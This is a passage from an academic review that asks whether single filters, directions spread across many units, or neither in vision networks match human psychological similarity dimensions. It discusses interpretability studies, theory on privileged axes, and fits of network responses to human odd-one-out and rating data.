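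The clearest cases of filters with recognisable roles come from the first layer. AlexNet, an early and influential convolutional network, learned filters that respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle and width. Many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond in a similar way, which neuroscientists call Gabor-like tuning. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) describe this similarity as especially striking because AlexNet was trained to name objects, not to detect edges.

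Matching a neuron is different from matching a psychological dimension. A person can attend to the angle of a line, which varies continuously. Each filter responds most at one angle and less on either side, so no single filter's response rises steadily with the angle. Filters are better suited to dimensions that measure how much of something an image contains, such as redness or the "repetitive/spiky" dimension in THINGS. SPoSE's values are also never negative, and neither are a filter's final responses, because a rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative responses to zero.

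In later layers, it is harder to tell what a filter does from its weights. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues call it the first framework they know of for comparing how interpretable different networks are. Bau and colleagues used images in which people had labelled the pixels that belong to various concepts, and compared these labels with the map of every convolutional unit in four networks. A unit counts as a lamp detector, for example, if its map overlaps enough with the pixels labelled "lamp". A network's score is the number of its units that match some concept.

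The method can find only concepts that people have labelled. More importantly for psychology, a lamp detector shows that the network separates lamps from other things, but people may not compare objects by how lamp-like they are.

Other researchers have tested whether people can predict what a unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues showed people the images that produced a unit's strongest and weakest responses, then asked which of two new images would also produce a strong response. Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on 80 units from each of nine networks. People chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 80% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

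Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the test. They replaced the images that produced the strongest responses with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little or no information about what the unit detects. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, people's scores should have dropped to 50%. Instead they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, presumably by working out what the unit did not respond to. With the original images, people scored 23 points above this baseline for ResNet-50 and about 27 points above it for the transformer, which reverses the order of the two networks. The 23-point gain still means that people can learn something about single units in a convolutional network. But the test covers only the extremes of a unit's range, and a psychological dimension must also order the objects in between correctly.

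The newest tests use directions across many units rather than single units. Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested the resulting features, each of which is such a direction. People either clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four more recent general-purpose models of about the same size.

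Models that matched people's broad groupings of objects tended to score higher, but the scores were not related to how well the models matched people's finer perceptual judgements. Six models are too few to establish much of a pattern.

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Irina Higgins and colleagues looked for direct matches between single units and single neurons. They used a β-VAE, a network that learns to compress pictures of faces into a few units and then rebuild the pictures. A penalty during training encourages the units to vary independently. Some units learned to represent attributes such as age or gender. These units corresponded closely to single neurons in a macaque brain area that responds selectively to faces, more closely than units from networks trained to classify images. This is some of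 the best evidence that one unit can match one neuron on a property that people have a word for. It is weaker evidence for such matches in ordinary filters, because the classification networks did worse and the β-VAE's penalty was designed to produce separate factors.

### Why a network's axes might not be arbitrary

If a network only multiplied and added, its axes would be arbitrary. Anyone could rotate the responses in one layer, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get exactly the same output. The ReLU prevents this because it acts on each unit separately.

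If two units have values of 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU changes the values to 0 (the sum of the units divided by √2) and −1.41 (the second unit minus the first, divided by √2). The ReLU then turns both into 0, and rotating back leaves both units at 0. The first unit's response is lost, so the rotated network computes something different.

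This explains why the unit axes are special for the computation, but not why the learned responses should line up with them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by changing the nonlinearity. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild images, with activation functions that acted along chosen directions instead of along the units. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the space and counted the responses inside it at each angle. The responses showed no clustering before training, but afterward they clustered around the directions the activation function acted on, or directly opposite them, rather than around the units' axes. There was no nonlinearity just before the layer Bird measured, so the clustering was learned rather than caused by values being cut off.

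That is good causal evidence, because Bird changed the preferred axes and the responses shifted to match. But it comes from simple fully connected networks on small images, and responses can cluster around an axis that has no meaning. Bird found some units that seemed to separate images with sky or water from woodland scenes, but these were hand-picked, and other units showed no such pattern.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether some axes are better for a network's task than others. They trained 180 convolutional networks of two designs to sort small images into ten classes. During training, they pushed one layer of each network either towards or away from the axes of the same layer in a reference network. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap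 was larger in deeper layers.

Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that privileged axes help a network perform its task. The result fits that idea, but it could also arise because their measure of alignment, SoftMatch, depends on the responses of the whole population as well as on single units. Pushing a network away from a successful reference may have removed useful information along with the axes, and pushing it towards the reference may have given it a partial copy of a good solution. A cleaner experiment would change only the rotation of the responses, keeping the distances between images the same.

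### When two networks must share their axes

Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that represent the same information must also use the same axes. Take two networks, A and B, and consider the values in one layer before the ReLU. "Weak alignment" means that a linear map converts A's values into B's for every image x in the task:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

Here T is a table of weights that loses no information, and a is a constant shift. T can mix A's units in any way. "Strong alignment" means that no mixing is needed, because each unit in A equals one unit in B multiplied by some non-zero number. (The number can be negative, so before the ReLU a filter for dark-to-light edges could match one for light-to-dark edges.)

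The theorem applies only to axes that the network uses. A ReLU unit is used if its input is positive for some images in the task and negative for others, the next layer gives its output some weight, and its switching point differs from those of the other units. If the input is always positive, the ReLU passes it through unchanged and the unit adds no nonlinearity.

If A and B are weakly aligned in two successive layers, and the units in both meet these conditions, every used unit of A in the earlier layer matches a different unit of B. Yamins and Nayebi express the result as a bound:

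AxisAlign ≥ m/d

AxisAlign is the fraction of A's units that have a match in B, and d is the number of units in A's layer. The task's difficulty is reflected in m, the fewest units any network of that design could use to reach A's performance. If a layer has 512 units and the task requires at least 400 of them, at least 78% must match. If the task requires only 50, the guaranteed minimum falls below 10%.

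The proof depends on the bend in the ReLU, where its output stops being flat and starts to rise. Suppose A has two units, p and q, and the next layer computes ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). If q stays at 1 while p rises from below zero, the sum is flat until p reaches 0 and then increases. Suppose B's units are the 45-degree mixtures (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2. A and B are weakly aligned in this layer, because each is a rotation of the other. But at p = 0 and q = 1, both of B's units are well above zero, so nothing in B's next layer can bend there. Multiplying and adding the outputs of that layer can't create the bend that A has, so A and B cannot also be weakly aligned in the next layer.

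The general proof extends this to any number of units. Each used unit in A creates a boundary, the set of points where its value is zero, and the next layer's response bends along it. If the next layers are weakly aligned, B's next layer must bend in the same places. B has a finite number of boundaries, so one of them must coincide with the boundary from A over some stretch. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the two units match.

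Another theorem does not require two successive layers to agree. If two networks are weakly aligned in a late layer, and each layer before it is "minimal", meaning roughly that no unit is redundant, then the networks are strongly aligned in those earlier layers. The exceptions require such precise relationships between weights that random weights would have zero probability of producing them.

This gives the single-filter view a serious theoretical basis. It also suggests that separately trained networks might learn the same filters because there are few ways to solve a hard task.

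### From shared axes to human dimensions

Nobody has measured m for the networks that researchers usually compare with people. Yamins and Nayebi think that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because layers are not very wide compared with the variety of images a network must classify. They suggest checking this by removing units or narrowing a layer until performance falls. Their guess is reasonable, but we can't yet put a number on the bound. It's also unclear whether brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour minimal brains because they save energy, but brains might equally keep spare neurons as protection against damage.

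The exact theorem also requires a perfect linear fit, which never happens with real data. A second version allows for errors by subtracting from the guarantee a penalty that grows with the square of the misfit in the two layers. The penalty depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any standard network, and an unfavourable constant can reduce the guarantee to zero. The theorem is therefore most likely to apply to two copies of the same network trained from different starting points. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Imran Thobani and others in which copies of an AlexNet-like network were close to linearly aligned before each nonlinearity, less aligned after it, and closely aligned again in the next layer. A network and a brain are much further from a perfect fit. Recordings of firing rates are also probably closer to a unit's value after the nonlinearity than before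 it, and a voxel mixes the responses of many neurons.

Convolutional networks add a further problem, because Yamins and Nayebi treat each filter at each position as a separate axis, before any pooling. Comparisons with psychological dimensions usually average a filter's responses over all positions, so the theorem would have to be restated for those averages. Two filters' averages would match if each position in one filter matched the same position in the other, with the same positive multiplier throughout, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

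Even if all the assumptions held, the conclusion would apply to networks and neurons, not to how people judge similarity. First-layer filters are the best-known example of tuning that networks share with the brain, yet people don't judge a chair to be like a table by comparing the output of one edge detector in one part of the image. Such judgements depend on later processing, which could combine hundreds of shared axes into a single dimension.

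### Units that respond to unrelated things

The main objection to the single-filter view is that many units seem to have no single meaning. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are "polysemantic", responding to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the standard example, a unit in the convolutional network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On a dimension defined by this unit, a cat would be closer to a car than to many other animals.

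The usual explanation for why one unit responds to several unrelated features is superposition. When a network has more features to represent than it has units, several unrelated features that rarely interfere with each other share the same unit. Many researchers therefore stopped studying single units and turned to sparse autoencoders.

Nick Cammarata replied in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find some of the original examples and now thinks they were misread. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata's best-known figure comes from a language model, Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata found that about 90% had one main function, around 7% had two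 related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

Most of the 2026 evidence for single-purpose neurons concerns language models, whose neurons are not convolutional filters. However, Cammarata also studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network. In the original network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. If other researchers confirm this, older networks such as InceptionV1 would be a poor choice for testing whether single filters match single human psychological dimensions.

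The same news report quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models is understood. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and concedes that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses to include. Weak responses tend to be to related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These responses may not matter much to someone trying to understand a network, but they matter for a psychological dimension because most objects in a collection would fall in the weak range.

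In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defend neurons by considering what they add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one clear meaning, but comparing objects by its response would make a hacking tool and a book of the Bible look similar. A match with a psychological dimension depends on the response to each object, so this finding does not solve the problem of neurons that respond to unrelated things.

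Other studies measure how many neurons a language model needs at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also found that neurons are sparse and easy to describe concisely. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

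*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models with the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twenty-fold. So, at least in language models, making the network larger does not bring it closer to the 14 or so dimensions that SPoSE uses for a typical object.

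A network's size also affects how finely its units divide up categories. Cammarata trained the improved InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range, and it stayed interpretable at every size. A small version has one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. So even if every filter has a clear meaning, whether a single filter matches a human dimension such as "vehicle" may depend on how many filters the network has. A large network might represent vehicles only as the sum of a dozen filters.

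## The view that dimensions are directions spread across many filters

On the second view, networks contain the dimensions people use, but these are usually spread across many filters, so researchers must find the right combinations of units to see them. For example, if a network represents vehicles only as the sum of a dozen filters, no single filter will match the human dimension for vehicles, but a weighted sum of them might. Most of the evidence comes from fitting network responses to human judgements, so its strength depends heavily on how much freedom the fit has and whether it works on new images.

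### Reweighting units to fit human judgements

Peterson and colleagues collected ten similarity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, for every pair of photographs within six sets of 120: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. To predict these ratings, they first used four unmodified convolutional networks, multiplying each unit's responses to the two images and adding up the products. The best predictions came from the 4,096 units in the last hidden layer of a version of VGG. But when the researchers arranged the animals in a tree by similarity, the human ratings produced clear branches for groups of related animals, and the network's responses did not.

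They then gave each unit its own weight, using regression. Each pair of images was one data point, with its rating as the outcome, and each unit's predictor was the product of its responses to the two images. With 4,096 predictors and only 7,140 pairs, an unrestricted fit would fit the noise in the ratings, so they used ridge regression, which limits this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. They fitted the weights to five-sixths of the data and tested them on the rest, rotating which sixth they held out.

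The table gives the share of variance in the ratings that VGG explained. In the "new pairs" column, each test pair was new, but its images had appeared in other pairs during fitting. In the "new images" column, neither image had appeared during fitting.

| Images | Original responses | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
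| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

On average, reweighting raised the score from 0.37 to 0.68 for new pairs but only to 0.49 for new images. About 60% of the improvement on new pairs therefore depended on using the same 120 photographs to fit the weights. Shuffling the predictors brought the score below 0.01, so the fit wasn't pure noise.

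Weights fitted to one set also predicted the other sets poorly. The animal weights explained 11% of the variance for fruits and 2% for furniture, less than the original network did. Peterson and colleagues compare the weights to attention in Nosofsky's model. If that comparison holds, some failure is expected, because the features that distinguish one fruit from another may not distinguish chairs. Fitting all six sets together raised the explained variance from 30% to 60%.

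They report similar success when they fitted weights to five sets and predicted the sixth, but those numbers are hard to believe. The score for fruits was 0.63, higher than both the score from weights fitted to fruits themselves and the agreement between people.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the weights capture something about people. Peterson and colleagues applied the weights to 120 new photographs of each kind and sorted them into two, three or four groups by predicted similarity. Other people then learned the groups by trial and error, and did better on groups based on the reweighted responses than on groups based on the original ones. When the researchers repeated the procedure with older, hand-designed image features, reweighting made the groups harder to learn.

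None of this shows whether psychological dimensions correspond to single filters or to directions spread across many. The method gives each unit one weight, which fits the single-filter view, but it needs thousands of units to predict the ratings, as one would expect if each dimension were spread out.

A rotation test like the one for Luo and colleagues' attention model would help here. A worse fit would be easier to interpret because no later layers have to process the rotated responses.

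### From thousands of units to a few directions

Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023), in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the restriction to single units. Their method first turns the 4,096 responses to an image, F, into a short list of numbers, each a weighted sum of all the responses. It then predicts the similarity of two images from those lists:

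s_ij = (B F_i) · (B F_j)

Each row of table B is one direction. With six rows, the model has 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 weights, compared with about 8.4 million in the version with a separate weight for every pair of units.

Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to beaks. A close-up of a wing gives responses of 1 and 0, and a close-up of a beak gives 0 and 1. With one weight per unit, the predicted similarity of the two images is 0 whatever the weights, because each unit's product includes a zero. A direction that adds the two units gives both images a value of 1, so their similarity is 1 × 1 = 1. A direction can therefore combine different pieces of visual evidence for the same thing, such as a bird.

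Using the ratings from Peterson and colleagues, Jha and colleagues varied the number of directions from 1 to 64. The fit to new images levelled off after about 10 to 20 directions. Six directions explained 60% of the variance for animals and 49% for the mixed set, while vehicles needed 16 directions to reach 45%. Some information was lost even with 64 directions, which scored 0.64 for animals, compared with 0.74 for reweighting all the units.

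Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the network's responses vary most, did worse than the fitted directions on five of the six sets. Much of the variation in the network's responses has little to do with how people compare the images.

Many of the directions were easy to interpret. The first direction for animals ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the fourth separated birds from the other animals. In the mixed set, the first ran from inanimate objects to dogs and people. With only two directions, the model split the animals into primates and non-primates, and with six it also separated groups such as birds, rodents, wild cats and grazing animals.

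However, the ratings did not determine these axes, since rotating the directions leaves the dot products unchanged. Jha and colleagues chose the axes afterwards by applying principal component analysis to the fitted responses. This method puts the direction with the most variation first, which is convenient for looking at pictures but does not explain what people attend to.

It is also hard to infer the number of human dimensions from the number of directions. Without using any human data, Jha and colleagues found that fewer than ten directions could preserve a network's accuracy at sorting images into 100 categories to within one percentage point. For a more varied set of 100 categories, 64 were enough. They conclude that the network's features are highly redundant. A few directions can separate many clusters, so a space that needs only six directions might still reflect dozens of attributes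 that people could attend to one at a time.

When Jha and colleagues fitted one model to all six sets, the shared directions worked well for animals, vehicles and the mixed set, but fruits, vegetables and furniture needed their own directions. This is another reason to doubt the high scores Peterson and colleagues reported for predicting a sixth set from the other five, because fruits, vegetables and furniture had three of the four highest scores.

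Oddly, the directions for animals also overlapped with those for vehicles. Jha and colleagues suspect that shared backgrounds, such as grass, sky and water, caused this. If so, directions fitted to human judgements can reflect parts of a photograph that people may have ignored.

### Keeping some units and removing the rest

Reweighting assumes that a network has the right features but gives them the wrong importance. In *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues suggest instead that the relevant units already have about the right importance, but irrelevant ones obscure them. They therefore prune the irrelevant units, which is equivalent to giving every unit a weight of either 1 or 0.

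They removed each of the 4,096 units in turn and measured how much the match with human ratings fell. They ranked the units by this loss, added them back one at a time from the most important down, and kept the set with the best match. They tested the selected units on the 20% of images they had left out. The table compares this pruning with their rerun of Peterson and colleagues' method on the same images.

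| Images | All units | Reweighted | Pruned | Average number of units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 557 |
| Mixed | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 830 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 605 |

Pruning improved the match for all six sets. Reweighting made it worse for three, which confirms that much of its apparent benefit came from familiar photographs. Reweighting the pruned units also lowered every score. Tarigopula and colleagues take this as evidence that the selected units were already suitably weighted. It could equally mean that a few thousand pairs of images are too few to estimate hundreds of extra weights.

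Removing units also affected classification much as attention did in Luo and colleagues' model. After the network was pruned for animals, 30% of its serious mistakes on non-animal images were to label them as animals, up from 5%.

These results don't fit either of the first two views neatly. Pruning leaves the units' own axes unchanged, but it keeps hundreds of units rather than the handful that the single-filter view implies. *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Truong, 2026) uses the same approach to remove whole filters, which is closer to the original question. Truong pruned the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, using two copies of the network trained on different image collections. In all 12 combinations of network and image set, the remaining filters predicted held-out ratings better than the full set did, though these ratings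 were for new pairs of images, not necessarily new images. In five of the 12, fewer than half the filters remained.

Removing a single filter rarely changed the average correlation with human ratings by more than 0.001. The important filters differed between sets. Filters' importance scores for fruits correlated with their scores for vegetables at 0.48 in one network and 0.67 in the other, but most correlations between other sets were between −0.2 and 0.2. If filters corresponded to human dimensions, one might have expected more overlap, because a dimension such as colour could matter for both fruits and cars.

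Truong also tested a property with an obvious dimension, the number of dots in a picture. Earlier researchers had found "number detectors", units whose responses change with the number of dots but not with their size or spacing. Truong looked for these in two brain-inspired convolutional networks and separately pruned the networks to match a table of distances between numbers. In the last layer before the output, the number detectors and the units kept by pruning overlapped by at most 9% of the smaller set. In one network trained on photographs, the standard test found 126 number detectors and pruning kept 66 units, none of which were number detectors.

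Truong concludes that similarity between networks and people belongs to the whole population of units rather than to specialised ones. The results for the last layer support this, but the overlap was high in some earlier layers and complete in a few. The target table also came from a formula, the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, rather than from new human judgements.

Pruning can improve the match with brain scans too. Tarigopula and colleagues used functional MRI data from two groups of people, each of which had viewed a different set of 144 photographs. Selecting units using human similarity judgements slightly raised the average match with eight brain regions. Selecting them using the brain data worked better, raising the average correlation from 0.08 to 0.13, even when the test used the other photographs and the other people. They also pruned whole filters in one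 convolutional layer to match responses in ventral temporal cortex, which raised the correlations for the two sets from 0.24 to 0.34 and from 0.17 to 0.24.

The selected units can seem unrelated to what the brain area responds to. For an area that responds selectively to faces, the best match on one set of photographs used seven of the network's 1,000 output units, labeled geyser, volcano, killer whale, steam locomotive, electric locomotive, steel arch bridge and strainer. Tarigopula and colleagues did not test this selection on new images, and they warn against concluding that the area responds to locomotives. The seven units together produce a pattern of distances similar to the area's. A unit can therefore contribute a lot to matching the overall geometry without sharing any meaning with the brain area.

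### Predicting human dimensions one at a time

Fitting overall similarity does not determine the axes, so a more direct test is to take dimensions already derived from people's choices and look for each one in a network. Researchers did this with the 49 SPoSE dimensions and 53 networks or parts of networks. For each dimension, they fitted a ridge regression that used the network's responses to predict the values of the 1,854 THINGS objects, which gave one direction per dimension. They then used the 49 predicted values to calculate how similar any two images should be.

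The best results came from networks trained on images paired with text. A convolutional one reached a correlation of 0.887 with the similarities that SPoSE implies, and the best transformer reached 0.888, so a convolutional design doesn't prevent a network from predicting these similarities well. The researchers then combined eight networks and tested them on 48 photographs of objects outside THINGS, for which other people had made new odd-one-out choices. The combined networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.898 with the similarity scores from those choices.

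For comparison, they asked people to rate the same photographs on each of the 49 dimensions. Similarities calculated from these ratings correlated at 0.838 with the independent scores, and adding them to the eight-network prediction made no significant difference. So the networks had most of the information in the human ratings.

The approach worked much less well when all the photographs came from one category (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture or vegetables), with correlations of at most 0.541. This isn't necessarily a failure of the networks, because dimensions learned from comparisons between very different objects may leave out what distinguishes one chair from another. But it does mean that the 0.898 applies to broad distinctions. That score also covers all 49 dimensions together, so a poorly predicted dimension would hardly affect it if that dimension contributed little to similarity.

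According to Jha and colleagues, Sanders and Nosofsky showed in 2020 that convolutional networks can also be trained to predict coordinates on the dimensions that multidimensional scaling recovers from human judgements. Such a network could supply Nosofsky's model with coordinates for photographs that nobody has rated. But its outputs match psychological dimensions because it was trained to match them, so they are no evidence that a network trained only to name objects would learn the same dimensions.

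### Separate subspaces and shared dimensions

For attention to work on directions, it helps if different properties occupy different directions. If the directions for size and colour overlap, stretching the space along one also changes distances along the other. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured this kind of separation, which they call factorization. Take the variation in responses that comes from changing only an object's pose. Let a be the part that lies along the directions other properties mainly affect, and b the part that lies outside them. Then

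factorization = 1 − a/(a + b)

If 2 of 10 units of variance overlap with the other properties, the score is 0.8. Separate groups of neurons for pose and identity would score highly, but so would two perpendicular directions that each involve every neuron, because rotating the whole space doesn't change the score.

In recordings from macaques, neural responses separated an object's identity from its position more in inferotemporal cortex than in V4. To test whether this separation helps identify objects, Lindsey and Issa altered the recorded data. They rotated the average responses to the objects relative to the variation in responses to each object, so that the two overlapped more. The amount of each kind of variation stayed the same, but a linear classifier became much worse at identifying the objects.

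They then measured how well a range of networks separated pose, viewpoint, lighting and background. Networks that separated these properties better tended to match brain and behavioural data more closely across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Networks whose responses changed little with pose or viewpoint were not consistently better matches. These are correlations across existing networks. The experimenters also chose the four properties, which are not the ones people mostly use to compare objects. The results still show that properties can be kept separate in a brain or a network without each having its own neurons.

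In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) took more than 200,000 principal components from networks that differed in their starting weights, designs or training tasks. Each component is a direction through one layer, and they did not choose in advance which properties to look for. They scored each component by how well regressions could predict it from other networks and, separately, from brain scans of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

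Most components were specific to one network and only weakly related to brain activity. A few appeared in nearly all the networks, and brain activity predicted these best. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its ten or even five most widely shared components, its RSA match with visual cortex rose slightly on average. Untrained networks also shared components, but these were less closely related to brain activity. In a late layer, the shared components of trained networks grouped images by content, such as food, animals and sports, while those of untrained networks mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark.

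This is strong evidence that networks and brains share some directions, and that network design matters less than one might think. But visual cortex may still have more than ten dimensions. Mahner and colleagues' simulations showed that RSA often misses dimensions that contribute little to overall distances, so removing them from a network may not reduce its measured similarity to the brain, even if the brain has them too. Principal components are also the axes along which responses vary most, and people may attend along quite different axes within the same space. Chen and Bonner did not compare their components with human judgements, so it is unclear whether the components resemble the six to 20 directions that Jha and colleagues found.

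### What a successful fit can establish

If a weighted sum of a network's responses predicts roundness in new images, the responses contain information about roundness, but the network may not use it. VGG's last hidden layer passes 4,096 numbers to an output layer, which computes 1,000 class scores as weighted sums. These scores can depend on at most 1,000 independent directions, so the responses could change along at least 3,096 other independent directions without affecting any score. A regression could find roundness along one of those. Researchers could check this by calculating how much of the fitted direction affects the output, or by changing the responses along it and seeing whether the output changes.

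When Tarigopula and colleagues applied the reweighting from Peterson and colleagues to VGG's responses, the network's accuracy at naming objects fell from 72.7% to 9.4%. This drop probably owes more to the many negative weights than to a conflict between the information people use to judge similarity and the information the network uses to classify objects. In the similarity formula, a negative weight makes a shared response count against similarity. Multiplying the response itself by that weight reverses its sign, a change that was absent from the output layer's training. A method that allowed only positive weights, and scaled the responses by the square roots of those weights, gave accuracy only slightly below that of the pruned networks, which scored between 56% and 66%.

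A good fit does not show that a direction is a natural axis either. If one weighted sum of units predicts food and another predicts redness, adding them predicts a mixture of the two. Successfully predicting the 49 dimensions is therefore not evidence for those particular axes. A direction can also predict a human dimension on ordinary photographs while responding to something slightly different.

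Supporters of the second view have a good reply to the complaint that a fitted direction is only the researcher's invention. Neurons in later brain areas also combine many inputs, roughly as a weighted sum, so a property spread across a thousand neurons is as available to them as one carried by a single neuron. Lindsey and Issa's altered recordings support this, since the arrangement of directions made a large difference to what a linear classifier could read. A later area could therefore use the direction, but to show that it does, researchers would have to find neurons there that respond to that weighted sum, or disturb the direction and observe a change in behaviour.

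Attention shows the problem more clearly. Suppose two neurons respond to an image with 1 and 0, and attention doubles the response along the direction that weights them equally. The responses become 1.5 and 0.5, so the second neuron has to become active even though the image did not activate it. Scaling each neuron's response separately can't do this, because any multiple of 0 is 0. Such scaling can stretch the space only along the neurons' own axes. It could still act on the combined dimension in a later area if a neuron there computed the sum, but the dimension would then belong to a single neuron in that area.

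## The view that networks rely on different image properties

The third view is that most apparent matches between networks and people are approximations, which fail on images where a visual pattern occurs without the property it usually accompanies, or vice versa. The most detailed evidence comes from a study that gave a network and people the same task and compared the resulting dimensions one by one.

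### A network in the odd-one-out task

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler, Güçlü and Hebart applied the odd-one-out task to VGG-16. They used 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, and recorded the 4,096 responses in the network's last hidden layer. To simulate a choice, they took three photographs and calculated the dot product of the responses for each pair. The pair with the largest product counted as the most similar, and the third photograph was the odd one out. They repeated this for 20 million random trios and compared the results with the 4.7 million human choices.

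They then ran VICE on both sets of choices with the same constraints, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions explained 84% of the variance in its similarities between images. The human dimensions explained 83% of the variance in people's similarities, which is 91% of what any model could explain given the noise.

One possible objection is that people were told to judge the object, while a network's responses depend on the whole photograph, including the background. The researchers therefore gave 300 trios to two new groups, telling one to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. Choices agreed about as well between the groups as within the first group, so the instruction probably made little difference.

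### Why the dimensions looked human

Many of the network's dimensions were easy to recognise. Some grouped objects by kind, such as food or technology, and others by appearance, such as being round, green or stringy. A few, such as "green and organic", mixed the two. Several reflected basic shapes, including boxes and tubes.

To study these dimensions in images outside the original set, the researchers used regression to predict each dimension from the 4,096 responses. The predictions explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension, and more than 85% for most. Each dimension was therefore close to a direction in the layer, in the sense of the second view.

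Using this regression, they tried three common methods for finding out what a dimension responds to. The first, Grad-CAM, produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a chosen value. The heat maps highlighted parts that fitted the dimension's apparent meaning.

For the second, they generated 100,000 random images with the image generator StyleGAN-XL, kept those with the highest values on a dimension, and adjusted them step by step to raise the values further. The resulting images fitted the labels that 12 people had given the dimensions after looking at photographs.

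Finally, they edited photographs, turning a white toilet black, making some bottles more curved and changing the background around a manhole. The relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected.

None of these methods involves a comparison with people's own dimensions. They can show that a dimension is related to animals without showing that it gives every animal a high value or everything else a low one. If the study had ended with these methods, it would still have looked like good support for the second view.

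### Visual and semantic dimensions

Two raters from the laboratory classified each dimension as visual, semantic (to do with an object's meaning or kind), a mixture, or unclear. They looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They agreed about 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

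Most of the human dimensions were semantic and only a few mixed semantic and visual properties, whereas a much larger share of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues call this a visual bias in the network, in contrast to a semantic bias in people. The number of unclear dimensions, which the raters couldn't interpret, was similar (five for people and six for VGG-16), but they explained 8.0% of the variance in the network's embedding and only 3.8% in the human one.

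The ratings depend on human opinion, so the researchers checked them against a model trained only on text. Its representation of an object's name should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones. For the human dimensions, these predictions separated the two types with up to 90% accuracy.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because people had judged one photograph of each object, while the network's choices covered 13. A property that varies between photographs of the same object, such as its colour or the angle of view, was therefore more likely to become a dimension for the network. This may explain some of the visual bias, but probably not the mismatches in individual dimensions.

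### Comparing the dimensions one by one

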